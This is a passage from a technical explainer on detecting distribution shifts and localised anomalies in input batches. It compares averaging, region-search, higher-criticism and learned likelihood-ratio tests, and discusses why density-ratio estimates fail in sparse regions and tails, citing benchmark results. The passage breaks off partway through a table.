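The localised anomaly is a far stronger departure than the global shift, but this makes it easier to detect only with a score that singles out the right interval. The anomalous inputs lie about 0.5 above the normal mean. Only one input in twenty is anomalous, so the batch average rises by just 0.025, while the other 950 inputs add only noise. This dilution affects any score, because the anomalies change its average by ε times the difference between its mean under s and its mean under p.

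### Searching region by region

When the location of an anomaly isn't known in advance, a monitor can divide the input space into regions and test each one for an excess of inputs. Suppose it uses 20 regions, each with 5% of the reference probability, so that each should contain about 50 of the 1,000 inputs. To keep the false-positive rate for the whole batch at 5%, the rate for each region can be only 0.25%, so the monitor raises an alarm when any region contains at least 71 inputs.

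The global shift raises the expected count in the highest region from 50 to 61, and changes the count in most other regions by much less. The search detects the shift in about 20% of batches, while the average detects it in 94%. The search misses it more often because it checks each small excess separately instead of adding them up.

The search still finds the anomaly near 0.5, but the signal in its region is 6.9 instead of 18.8. That region is wider than the anomaly, so it contains more normal inputs. Narrower regions would fit better, but there would be more of them, which raises the alarm threshold. The threshold is 1.6 standard deviations with one region, 2.8 with 20, 3.9 with 1,000 and 5.3 with a million.

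That is a small disadvantage when the anomaly is strong. The larger difficulty is how quickly the number of regions grows with the number of features. Dividing each of ten features into 20 intervals gives about 10¹³ regions, almost all of them empty.

Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2011), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, compare the two strategies in a simpler setting. There are many groups, and each has one measurement with standard normal noise. One test adds up the squares of all the measurements, and the other looks only at the largest. With 10,000 groups and a 5% false-positive rate, their power is approximately:

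| Departure | Sum of squares | Largest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| One group shifts by 6 | 8% | 92% |
| Every group shifts by 0.3 | nearly 100% | 10% |

Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that, for large problems, the sum is close to the best possible test when the number of shifted groups is at least about the square root of the total, which is 100 out of 10,000. The largest measurement is close to the best possible test when that number is at most about the fourth root of the total, which is 10 out of 10,000. Between these limits, both can miss effects that a better test would catch.

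### A compromise between averaging and searching

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) analyses a test for the cases in between. The test counts how many inputs exceed a threshold, compares the count with the number expected by chance, and repeats this for a range of thresholds. The test statistic is the largest excess, measured in standard deviations.

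One of their simulations has a million inputs, of which 1,000 come from a normal distribution with mean 2.04 instead of 0. These anomalies move the average of all the inputs by 2.0 standard errors. The best threshold for detecting them is 4.07, about twice the value at which they are most common. Only about 21 anomalies exceed it, but only about 23 normal inputs do too, so the excess is 4.3 standard deviations. With a threshold of 2.04, the excess is 3.4 standard deviations.

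Donoho and Jin prove that, as the number of inputs grows, their test succeeds whenever a test given ε and the anomalies' mean would succeed. They also prove that Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the inputs' p-values, fails if the anomaly fraction is small enough. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extends the first result to many distributions other than the normal.

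However, the test searches only over thresholds of a single score, so it works best when anomalies are concentrated at one end of that score. For the inputs near 0.5, the best threshold on x gives an excess of 2.3 standard deviations, compared with the 18.8 available.

Kernel tests such as MMD can also miss a localised anomaly. *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics* (2026) cites a 2021 result that, when there are many variables, common kernel tests can mainly reflect the mean and variance of each variable and miss other differences. A new camera that brightens every picture changes those means, but a small cluster of odd pictures barely changes them.

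### Early experiments on images

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues showed how the share of affected images in a batch influences the detection of a shift, using real images. They trained a ResNet-18 on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photographs (CIFAR-10), then altered 10%, 50% or all of the images in a batch. They added noise, rotated and shifted pictures, made small changes designed to fool the classifier, or removed pictures of one class. Batches had 10 to 10,000 images, and every test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

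Each monitor first reduced an image to a few numbers, then tested those numbers for a difference. The reductions included principal components, random projections and autoencoders. The best one overall was the classifier's own softmax output. For each of its ten probabilities, the monitor measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test), and it raised an alarm if any gap passed a threshold corrected for the ten tests. Averaged over all the kinds of alteration, it detected these shares of shifts:

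| Images in the batch | 10% altered | 50% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 14% | 26% |
| 50 | 24% | 52% | 61% |
| 100 | 25% | 53% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 72% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 66% | 85% | 86% |

For a fixed score, the formula above implies that a batch with 10% of its images altered needs 100 times as many images as a fully altered one. The table roughly agrees at higher detection rates, where 10,000 images with 10% altered did about as well as 100 fully altered images. At lower detection rates, the factor was nearer 20. The table's figures are averages over very different alterations, so there is little reason to expect a close match.

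Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit the 10% case better. It would work for a picture turned by 90 degrees, which looks unusual by itself, but not for a class that has become rarer, since each remaining picture is normal. Their monitor detected the removal of pictures from one class in only 40% of tests with 1,000 images and 70% of tests with 10,000.

A monitor can also miss a shift that affects every image if the shift does not change the numbers chosen for monitoring. The best monitor detected the weakest noise in only 10% of tests, even with 10,000 images.

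A classifier trained to separate the two samples detected fewer shifts than the softmax outputs did. It detected 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000, compared with 47% and 79% for the softmax outputs. It had to learn the difference from half of the data, and the test used only its accuracy, which is a weak statistic for small anomalies. But it could show where a difference was. When the monitors detected an unexpected difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard benchmark, many of the images that the classifier ranked as most unusual were sixes. The training sixes lean slightly to the right and the test sixes are more open. This localised shift did not harm the digit classifier.

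### Testing globally, then locally

*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) formalises this kind of follow-up. It first tests whether p and q are the same everywhere and, if it finds a difference, tests individual locations. Both steps use a regression that estimates the probability that an input at x is an inspected one. *Local Two-Sample Testing* (2017) applies the idea to galaxies, which have too many measured properties for a grid of regions. It trains a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on some of the galaxies and runs the local tests at the positions of the others, so it runs no tests in regions without data.

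*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (August 2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese ride-hailing company Didi, applies a similar procedure to road tests of self-driving cars. The researchers wanted to compare software versions fairly, since a new version may seem better only because it drove in easier traffic. Their main data set has about 177,000 recordings, each 10 to 15 seconds long, of another vehicle cutting in.

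The procedure has four steps:

1. A transformer network compresses each recording into 64 numbers.
2. A second network learns to tell the two sets of recordings apart. Its advantage is its accuracy on held-out recordings minus one half.
3. If a cautious lower estimate of the advantage is below 0.01, the procedure reports no shift. If it is above 0.1, the procedure reports a global shift. In both cases it stops.
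4. Otherwise, it takes each held-out recording's nearest neighbours and counts how many come from each set. It flags neighbourhoods where the split is too uneven to be chance, after a correction for the number of neighbourhoods tested.

Suppose a neighbourhood has 100 recordings and 65 come from the second set. If the sets are locally the same, a split at least that uneven has a probability of 0.35%. With thousands of neighbourhoods, many such splits would occur by chance, so the fourth step needs the correction.

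#### Results

The researchers first tried the procedure on artificial data with one variable and 20,000 points in each sample. The classifier was 49.9% accurate when nothing had changed, 53.1% when 10% of the points came from a narrow bump, and 64.9% after a global change. The procedure identified all three cases correctly. The classifier's p-value was 0.012 for both the bump and the global change because the researchers ran too few permutations to get a smaller one, so accuracy was the better guide to the size of the shift.

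On real recordings with the same driving software, the classifier was 53.3% accurate at telling one week from another in the same region, and 66.5% accurate at telling one region from another in the same week. The accuracy between regions is far above the cut-off for a global shift. For the two weeks, the local step found more cut-ins by large vehicles in one, more U-turns in the other, and temporary roadworks that slowed cars down. These are plausible explanations, but nobody knows all the differences between the weeks, so the experiment cannot give a detection rate.

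The researchers then used the flagged regions to correct a measure of uncomfortable driving. If a kind of scene was twice as common in the second period, they counted each recording of it from the first period twice. In a broader data set with about 90,000 scenes a day, the first day's rate of uncomfortable events was 4.2% below the second day's and 6.5% below the third's. The correction reduced these gaps to 0.6% and 1.0%. But each day had about 1,000 such events, so if the scenes were independent, chance alone would typically make two days differ by about 4%. The close agreement after the correction is therefore weak evidence that it works.

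#### What the global gate misses

The cut-off of 0.01 makes the procedure miss small localised anomalies. Even a perfect classifier has an advantage of at most half the anomaly fraction, because it can at best recognise every anomaly and guess on the rest. Anomalies that make up less than 2% of the recordings can therefore reach the local step only through a chance fluctuation in the measured accuracy. If 0.5% of 20,000 inputs fell in the interval near 0.5 from the earlier example, the best possible signal would be 8.4 standard deviations, yet the procedure would report no shift. The cut-off may be acceptable for comparing average driving performance, but it would be a poor choice for a monitor meant to detect rare dangers.

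The global step was also much more stable than the local one. The researchers repeated the experiment with 10 or 128 numbers per recording instead of 64, and with an extra constraint on the 64. The classifier detected a shift every time, with an accuracy between 54% and 56%. The regions flagged by the local step, however, had almost no overlap with the original ones when the researchers used 10 numbers, and the step flagged no regions with 128 numbers or the extra constraint. Changing the network can therefore move or remove local differences in the representation while preserving a global one.

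## Why are anomalies in dense regions hard to detect?

Suppose a monitor inspects 10,000 inputs and 50 of them are anomalous, so ε is 0.005. All 50 fall in one region, or cell, of feature space. How well the monitor can detect them depends on how many normal inputs share the cell. The table compares a dense cell with a sparse one:

| | Dense cell | Sparse cell |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the reference probability | 20% | 0.04% |
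| Expected inputs if nothing has changed | 2,000 | 4 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 40 | 2 |
| Average count with the 50 anomalies | 2,040 | 54 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 1 | 25 |
| Contribution to the likelihood-ratio statistic | 0.8 | 181 |
| Share of the cell's inputs that are anomalous | 2.5% | 93% |

The dense cell gains only 40 inputs because the anomalies replace 50 normal inputs, about ten of which would have fallen in that cell. The signal-strength formula from the previous section also gives 1 and 25 standard deviations.

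For a cell with N expected and O observed inputs, D'Agnolo and Wulzer give the contribution to the likelihood-ratio statistic as

2 × (N − O + O log(O/N))

For the dense cell, this is 2 × (2,000 − 2,040 + 2,040 × log 1.02), or 0.8. For the sparse cell, it is 2 × (4 − 54 + 54 × log 13.5), or 181. Random variation alone contributes about 1 per cell on average, which is more than the anomalies add in the dense cell.

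Even an operator who knew which dense cell to watch would usually miss the anomalies. With a 5% false-positive rate, the alarm would sound at 2,067 inputs, and the count would reach that level in only about a quarter of batches. In sparse regions, the operator would not need to know which cell to watch. If the whole space were divided into 2,500 cells as sparse as the second one, an alarm at 15 inputs in any cell would keep the false-positive rate for the batch at 5%, and a count of 54 is far above that threshold. The anomalies would have to number about 1,250, or one input in eight, to stand out by 25 standard deviations in the dense cell.

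### What a single input can reveal

Flagging every input gives 50 correct alarms in each cell, but four false alarms in the sparse cell and 1,990 in the dense one. A stricter rule does not raise the share of correct alarms if anomalies are spread through the dense cell in the same way as normal inputs. For example, flagging half of the cell catches about 25 anomalies and 995 normal inputs, so 2.5% of the alarms are still correct. A threshold on distance or density only chooses which part of the cell to flag, and every part has the same mixture of anomalies and normal inputs.

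Most such monitors would do even worse, because they flag inputs that are far from the reference data or have low density. If the dense cell is the densest fifth of the reference distribution, a density score rates all 50 anomalies as more normal than the 80% of normal inputs outside the cell. Its AUROC is 0.10, a reversal like the one in which house numbers received high likelihoods. Reversing the score raises the AUROC to 0.90, but it would then flag the dense cell first, where 97.5% of inputs are normal. The AUROC does not reflect this because it does not depend on the fraction of inputs that are anomalies.

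Knowing both distributions exactly would not help either. The density ratio in the dense cell is 1.02, so an input there has a 2.5% chance of being anomalous, and nothing else in its features can change that. A classifier that uses the same features has the same limit, however many labelled anomalies it is trained on. It would make the fewest mistakes by calling every input in the cell normal.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats were a real example of this. With enough data, a batch test can still show that the dense cell has too many inputs, but it cannot identify which 50 of the 2,040 are the anomalies.

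### A benchmark with peaks in the bulk and the tail

Physicists have tested NPLM, the learned likelihood-ratio test described earlier, on small anomalies in both kinds of region. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2023), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, use a reference with 2,000 expected events and one feature, x, whose density falls as e^(−x). About 400 events lie beyond x = 1.6 and only three beyond x = 6.4. They add one of these signals:

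- a narrow peak in the tail, with 10 events around x = 6.4
- a narrow peak in the bulk, with 90 events around x = 1.6
- a broad excess towards the tail, with 90 events distributed as x²e^(−x)

The two peaks have the same width, but about two reference events lie within two standard deviations of the tail peak's centre, compared with about 263 for the bulk peak.

The next table gives the median significance in standard deviations. The "ideal" test uses the exact shape and size of the signal, so no other test can do better. The last column comes from *Learning new physics efficiently with nonparametric methods* (2022), which replaces NPLM's neural network with a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels and uses the same signals.

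| Signal | Events added | Ideal test | NPLM, network | NPLM, kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak in the tail | 10 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Broad excess | 90 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Peak in the bulk | 90 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The bulk peak is harder to detect than a tail peak with the same number of events, even though it looks at first like the easiest signal to find. Grosso and colleagues sized every signal so that the ideal test would reach roughly five standard deviations, which took nine times as many events for the bulk peak as for the tail peak. With 10 events at x = 1.6, even the ideal test would reach only about 0.7 standard deviations. Missing events in the tail are also easy to detect. Deleting everything beyond x = 5.07 removed only about 13 events, yet the ideal test reached 4.5 standard deviations.

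A fairer measure of NPLM is the share of the ideal significance that it reaches. The network version reaches 75% for the bulk peak and 53% for the tail peak, while the kernel version reaches 54% and 52%. The network's better result in the bulk may therefore reflect that particular network more than the method.

Results from other versions of the benchmark are not directly comparable. D'Agnolo and colleagues doubled the broad excess to 180 events and allowed for errors in the reference. D'Agnolo and Wulzer's original paper reports only 35 events in the bulk peak and an ideal significance of 4.1, but 35 events could give a significance of only about 2.3, so at least one of the two reported numbers must be wrong.

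#### Tests that favour one region

Some tests detect anomalies much better in the tail than in the bulk. The classical Anderson–Darling test compares the cumulative distributions of two samples and gives more weight to differences in the tails. In this benchmark, a difference at x = 6.4 gets about 100 times the weight of one at x = 1.6. Grosso and colleagues found that the test did as well as NPLM on the tail peak and slightly better on the broad excess, but failed badly on the bulk peak.

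A test based on a classifier's accuracy can miss small anomalies in the tail as well as in the bulk. Suppose a classifier compares the 10,000 inspected inputs with 10,000 reference inputs, labels everything in the sparse cell as inspected and guesses everywhere else. It gets about 25 more correct answers in that cell than it would by guessing, but the number of correct guesses elsewhere has a standard deviation of 71.

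Grosso and colleagues saw this happen with the tail peak. The accuracy test raised an alarm no more often than it did on normal data. NPLM's statistic, which weights events by the learned log ratio, avoids the problem. D'Agnolo and Wulzer checked this by discarding every event below x = 4 on the scale used here, which removes 98% of the reference. The median significance of the tail peak hardly changed, from 3.2 to 3.1. (Their 3.2 is higher than the 2.5 in the table, but they let the network make much sharper changes.)

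Grosso and colleagues helped develop NPLM and took most of their benchmarks from earlier papers on it, so the comparison may favour their method. Accuracy and similar measures did better than the likelihood ratio on one set of real data, which consisted of batches of 250 readings from a particle detector, with between 50% and 70% of each batch recorded under faulty settings. Grosso and colleagues do not have a full explanation, but suggest that 250 readings may be too few to learn the ratio well.

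### How much more data helps

The signal in the dense cell grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so reaching five standard deviations takes 25 times as many inputs. With 250,000 inputs, the cell would contain about 51,000 where 50,000 were expected. A monitor that receives 10,000 inputs a day would need 25 days to collect that many. The count would then be strong evidence that something had changed, but only 2.5% of the inputs in the cell would be anomalous.

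At first, the significance of a learned test can grow faster than the square root of the amount of data. In D'Agnolo and Wulzer's tail-peak problem with an uninformative second feature, doubling the data raised the median significance from 1.4 to 2.3, whereas square-root growth would have raised it only to 2.0. *Learning Multivariate New Physics* (2019) reports that, in examples with five features, NPLM's significance grew in proportion to the amount of data, while the significance of a search designed for the signal grew with the square root. This is probably because extra data also help the network learn where the anomaly is. But the faster growth cannot continue once NPLM approaches the performance of the ideal test, which in the dense cell reaches only one standard deviation with 10,000 inputs.

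The reference must also become more accurate as the batch grows. If the monitor estimates the expected 2,000 from a reference sample of 10,000 inputs, that estimate also has a standard deviation of 40, and the signal falls from 1 to 0.7. A larger reference sample reduces this error, but it does not correct a reference that is slightly wrong or out of date. If a harmless change raises the share of normal inputs in the dense cell from 20% to 20.4%, the count rises by 40, as much as the anomalies would raise it. Collecting more data then makes a false alarm more likely too. The same 2% relative error would add less than a tenth of an input in the sparse cell.

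The shape of an anomaly can sometimes distinguish it from errors in the reference. D'Agnolo and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the total number of events and in the scale of the measurements. This did not reduce NPLM's sensitivity to the narrow peaks, even the one in the bulk, because neither error can produce a narrow peak. It did reduce sensitivity to the broad excess, because an error in the scale can produce a similar excess.

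### Finer resolution and better features

Dividing the dense cell into smaller ones helps if the anomalies are concentrated in a few of them. Suppose all 50 fall in a hundredth of the cell, which holds 0.2% of the reference probability. About 70 inputs then appear where 20 were expected, an excess of 11 standard deviations, and 71% of them are anomalous. The operator can also search all 500 cells of that size, since setting the alarm threshold at 40 inputs keeps the false-positive rate below 5%.

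But if the anomalies are spread evenly through the dense cell, each of the hundred smaller cells averages 20.4 inputs instead of 20. The excess in each is only 0.09 standard deviations, and the share of anomalies is 2.5% everywhere. Searching the small cells separately is then worse than counting the whole cell once.

The right resolution depends on the anomaly. Grosso and colleagues tried histograms with different numbers of bins and found that narrow bins suited localised signals and wide bins broad ones. A histogram with the right number of bins could match NPLM, but they could identify that number only after seeing the results.

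Kernel width plays a similar role in the kernel version of NPLM. *Multiple testing for signal-agnostic searches of new physics with machine learning* (2024) explains that a small width makes the model overfit, while a large one makes it behave like a linear model. The usual rule sets the width at the 90th percentile of the distances between pairs of reference points. In the one-feature benchmark this gives 2.3, about 14 times the standard deviation of either peak. The kernel test still reached 2.8 standard deviations for the bulk peak, because a sum of many wide curves can form a narrower one. Moderate changes in the width made little difference. A developer who expects rare anomalies in the bulk can also build a model specifically to look for them, but this requires assuming more about their shape.

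When the anomalies and normal inputs overlap completely in the existing features, only a new feature can separate them. Suppose the monitor gains a feature that is present in 90% of the anomalies but only 2% of the normal inputs in the dense cell. About 85 inputs in the cell would have that feature when 40 were expected, an excess of seven standard deviations, and 53% of those inputs would be anomalous. For the dogs and cats, the feature might describe the shape of the muzzle.

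A feature that is equally common in both groups leaves the share of anomalies at 2.5%. It also gives a learned test more noise to fit, as the uninformative feature did in D'Agnolo and Wulzer's experiment.

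## Why are learned detectors unreliable in the tails?

An anomaly far from all the reference data should be the easiest kind to detect. If the reference is a standard normal distribution, an input at x = 10 lies ten standard deviations from the mean, and a monitor that scores inputs by distance will flag it even with no data nearby. In the benchmarks above, nearest-neighbour distances in feature space separated far-OOD images from CIFAR-10 with AUROCs of 0.93 or more.

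A learned density ratio can do much worse on the same inputs. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey of methods for estimating such ratios, explains that they behave well where there is data but are unconstrained elsewhere. A cluster of anomalies in the tail still stands out in a batch, as with the count of 54 where four were expected. But the ratio a network assigns to a particular distant input may be far too high or far too low.

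### Regions with no reference data

Suppose that none of 10,000 reference inputs lies in some region. The region's probability under the reference distribution, P, could be zero, but it could also be small. The chance that all 10,000 inputs miss the region is

(1 − P)^10,000 ≈ e^(−10,000P)

This probability falls to 5% when P is about 3 in 10,000, so at 95% confidence the empty region rules out only values of P above that. For a sample of N_R reference inputs, the limit is about 3/N_R.

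If one of 10,000 inspected inputs then falls in the region, the natural estimate of its probability under q is 1 in 10,000. The reference distribution could have three times that probability there, so the density ratio may well be below one. A flexible classifier will still output a value close to 1 at that input, which corresponds to an enormous ratio.

More inputs in the same region would settle whether p and q differ there. If p = q and the samples are the same size, each input in the region is equally likely to come from either sample, so the chance that all k come from the inspected sample is 1/2^k. That is 50% for one input, 3% for five and less than one in a trillion for 50. A larger reference sample also helps. With ten reference inputs for each inspected one, the chance is 9% for one input and 0.8% for two.

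These figures assume that the operator chose the region before looking at the data. An operator who chooses it afterwards can always draw a region around a new input that is small enough to contain no reference inputs. Normal inputs also land in empty regions more often than the bound for a single region, because there are many such regions. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard result in statistics, shows how often this happens. If the operator divides the space into cells, the probability that the next normal input falls in an empty cell is about equal to the share of reference inputs that are alone in their cells. If 300 of the 10,000 reference inputs are alone, about 3% of normal inputs will fall in empty cells.

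Missing data can even leave the training loss without a minimum. *Existence of Direct Density Ratio Estimators* (Banzato, Drton and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example for KLIEP (Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure), a standard method. The reference values are −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the model assumes that q(x)/p(x) is proportional to e^(Δx). If the inspected values average 1, the best Δ is 0.42. If they average 3, beyond every reference value, increasing Δ always lowers the loss, so the fitted ratio becomes steeper without limit.

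Banzato and colleagues prove that a minimum exists only when the inspected average lies inside the convex hull of the reference points, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. When the model uses many features, the average will probably fall outside the hull. Adding a penalty for large values of Δ restores the minimum only if the penalty's weight is at least the distance from the average to the hull, which is 1 in the example. In their experiments, the weights considered in earlier theory were sometimes too small.

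### The density chasm

A related problem arises when both samples are large but barely overlap. A classifier can then separate them almost perfectly but estimate the density ratio very poorly. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call this the density chasm in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*.

They demonstrated this with two normal distributions centred on 0, one with a standard deviation of 0.000001 and the other with a standard deviation of 1. They drew 10,000 points from each. The log of the narrow density divided by the broad one is

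log r(x) = 13.8 − wx²

where the true w is about 5 × 10¹¹. They gave the classifier this exact form, so that w was the only thing it had to learn, and searched a grid of values for the lowest loss. The result was still far from the true value.

The sample contains almost no information about w. Nearly all the points from the narrow distribution lie within 0.000004 of zero, while the closest point from the broad one is typically about 0.000125 away. Any boundary in the gap separates the samples perfectly, and the loss barely changes as the boundary moves. If the closest broad point is at that typical distance, the loss is lowest when w is about 2 × 10⁹, which is nearly 300 times too small. At x = 0.00001, ten standard deviations out for the narrow distribution, the true ratio is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, but the fitted ratio is about 800,000. The true and fitted ratios both classify all 20,000 training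 points correctly.

Enough data would eliminate the problem, but the amount required can be impractical. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022) explain in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* that the usual classification loss recovers the correct log ratio when both samples are large. In an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues, however, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

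They measure the gap between two distributions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log density ratio over inputs from the first distribution, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. They found that ratio estimates usually failed above about 20 nats. This is only a rough guide, since estimation fails in their own one-dimensional example at just 13.3 nats. *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, a 2026 paper on a related estimation problem, cites formal results showing that the sample size needed to estimate the divergence reliably grows exponentially with the divergence. At 20 nats, the exponential factor e²⁰ is about 485 million.

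A small localised anomaly rarely creates such a wide gap between the reference and inspected distributions. If a share ε of the inspected inputs is anomalous, the divergence of q from p is at most ε times that of the anomalies from p. For example, if 0.5% of the inputs come from a source whose divergence from p is 1,000 nats, the divergence of q from p is at most 5 nats. The density chasm therefore mainly arises in global shifts, where most or all inputs move far from the reference distribution. The batch alarm is then correct, because the samples do differ, but the operator cannot trust the ratio to rank individual inputs.

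### Dividing the gap into smaller steps

Telescoping estimation replaces one easy classification problem with several harder ones. Rhodes and colleagues' procedure has three steps:

1. Create intermediate samples, called waymarks, by pairing points from the two distributions and mixing each pair in gradually changing proportions.
2. Train a classifier to separate each sample from the next, and convert its output into a density ratio.
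3. Multiply the ratios together. The intermediate densities cancel, which leaves the ratio between the two original distributions.

In the one-dimensional example, three evenly spaced waymarks would divide the millionfold difference in standard deviation into four roughly 32-fold steps. Telescoping gave a more accurate answer with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000.

The last step is the weak one because computing the ratio at one input requires the monitor to evaluate every classifier there, even though most of them were trained on waymarks that may lie far from that input. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but did not find that it caused problems in their experiments. They suggested that the classifiers might generalise better if they shared parameters.

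In *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers used to estimate a density ratio can make large errors on points outside their training distributions. They used two well-separated normal distributions with three intermediate distributions, called waymarks, between them. Each classifier was accurate on the distributions it was trained on but inaccurate on points from the two original distributions, and these errors carried over into the product of the classifiers' estimated ratios.

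Their alternative trains one classifier on samples from all the distributions, with one class per distribution. If its outputs before the softmax are h₁(x) for the first distribution and h₂(x) for the second, the log ratio is h₁(x) − h₂(x). This multinomial method also needs at least one auxiliary distribution that overlaps with both. In one dimension, they used a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a normal curve but has much heavier tails, so its points fill the space between and beyond the two samples.

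The true divergence between a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.08 and one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.15 is 356 nats. A single classifier estimated 20 nats, telescoping 208 and the multinomial method 360. This was an easy test because the classifier had the correct mathematical form for normal distributions. But the multinomial method also did fairly well with the same classifier when some of the distributions were replaced with heavier-tailed ones. In one such case with 320 variables, it estimated 51 nats when the true value was 54.

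Estimating the ratio with an auxiliary distribution still does not guarantee accuracy. In a problem with 40 variables, the estimated divergence was 120 when the true value was 100. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the error and that the choice of auxiliary distribution has a large effect. Even an accurate divergence estimate does not prove that the ratio is accurate everywhere, because the divergence is an average over inputs from one distribution and gives little weight to regions where those inputs are rare.

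Researchers are still working on the problem. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation*, distinguish the density chasm from a "support chasm", in which the two distributions cover regions that overlap too little. They connect the samples with a diffusion process, whose added noise spreads the intermediate samples over a wider region. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists other recent approaches, including continuous paths between the distributions and invertible networks that map both samples into a common feature space. According to *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, the objection to telescoping applies to methods that use intermediate distributions in general, because the inputs of interest may be far from some or all of those distributions.

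#### When more data does not help

Some networks underestimate large ratios even when given much more training data. In *Toward Asymptotic Optimality*, Ebihara, Miyagawa and colleagues (2023) studied networks that add up evidence over a sequence of observations to decide which of two sources produced it. When the true log ratio was large, the estimates levelled off below it. Increasing the training set from 80,000 sequences to a million did not reduce the error, so this problem is different from the density chasm.

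They attribute the error to techniques that keep a network's weights or internal values small, such as weight decay and layer normalisation. Developers use these techniques to stabilise training and reduce overfitting. Less restrictive network components lowered the error in their experiments.

### Extrapolation by ReLU networks

Far from both samples, a network's output depends on how its architecture extrapolates. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) study classifiers whose only nonlinear parts are piecewise linear, such as the ReLU function, max(0, t). They prove that these classifiers become arbitrarily confident as the input moves away from the training data in almost every direction.

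The proof follows from how such a network divides the input space. Each ReLU unit switches between zero and a linear function. Together, the units divide the space into a finite number of convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. A straight line outwards from the origin cannot leave a convex region and later return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there.

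In that last region, the logits for an input αx are

f_k(αx) = α(v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for class k. Unless two classes tie for the highest slope, one logit pulls away from all the others as α increases, and its softmax probability approaches 1.

For example, suppose two logits at distance α are 0.5α and 0.3α + 2. At a distance of 10, they are equal, and each class has a probability of 50%. The first class's probability rises to 88% at 20 and 99.97% at 50. It rises because the input has moved further along a line on which that class's logit has the steeper slope, not because the input looks more like that class.

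The same argument applies to a classifier that separates reference inputs from inspected ones. As inputs move farther from the training data, its log density ratio eventually rises or falls in a straight line, with a slope that the network learned elsewhere. The monitor therefore either flags distant inputs with unjustified certainty or scores them as overwhelmingly normal, depending on the sign of that slope. This matters most when a developer trains the network on one batch and then uses it to score later inputs, which may lie in directions where the first batch had no data.

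To test the theorem, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger numbers until the classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and only 1.5 for one trained on handwritten digits. The scaled images usually had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers moved those values to the nearest valid ones, about 99% or more of the images still received a confidence above 95%.

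Ordinary noise was less of a problem, with the CIFAR-10 network averaging 83% confidence on it, compared with 95% on real test images. The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded, and it doesn't cover transformers, because their attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. It does show that accuracy on the training data gives no assurance about distant inputs.

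Rescaling the softmax cannot remove the problem, because the gap between the logits still grows without limit as the input is scaled up. Hein and colleagues instead trained the network to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including the nearby variations on which it was most confident. On CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC for detecting noise from 0.83 to 1.00 and for house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98, but for CIFAR-100 photographs it stayed at about 0.85. The network could still reach 99.9% confidence on scaled noise, but the median scaling factor required rose from 8.1 to 45.3. Networks built from local kernels, by contrast, return to equal probabilities far from the data.

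### Putting a limit on the ratio

A developer can limit the damage from extreme estimates by clipping them. When estimating the KL divergence, *Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (2026) clips the density ratio to a range whose bounds it assumes are known. In a monitor that averages log ratios over 1,000 inputs, a single extreme log ratio of 100 raises the average by 0.1. Clipping the ratio at 20 limits its log to about 3, so the same input raises the average by only about 0.003.

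Clipping the ratio makes all inputs above the limit look equally unusual, so a true ratio of 1,000 becomes indistinguishable from one of 20. Choosing the limit also requires some idea of how large the true ratio can be. Clipping cannot correct a network that extrapolates downwards when the ratio should be high. If the network gives a distant anomaly a ratio near zero, raising that to a lower limit of 0.1 will still not trigger an alarm.

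The relative density ratio introduced earlier, q/(αq + (1 − α)p), has a smoother limit of 1/α. The choice of α determines how much of the difference between the distributions remains:

| True ratio q/p | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.05 |

Yamada and colleagues show that the error in their divergence estimate depends on the largest value of the ratio, so a larger α makes estimation easier. But with α = 0.95, even a thousandfold excess moves the relative ratio only 5% away from 1, and a test can easily miss the difference. They compared α values of 0, 0.5 and 0.95 on ten benchmark data sets in which half of one sample came from a different class. On every data set, α = 0.95 missed at least as many changes as the better of the other two values.

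They also tried the relative ratio as a score for single inputs. The reference was a normal distribution with independent features, and 5% of the inspected inputs came from a copy of it shifted by three standard deviations. They put the reference on top, as p/(αp + (1 − α)q), so that low values marked anomalies. With 100 inputs in each sample, the average AUROCs were:

| Number of features | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.95 |
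|---|---|---|---|
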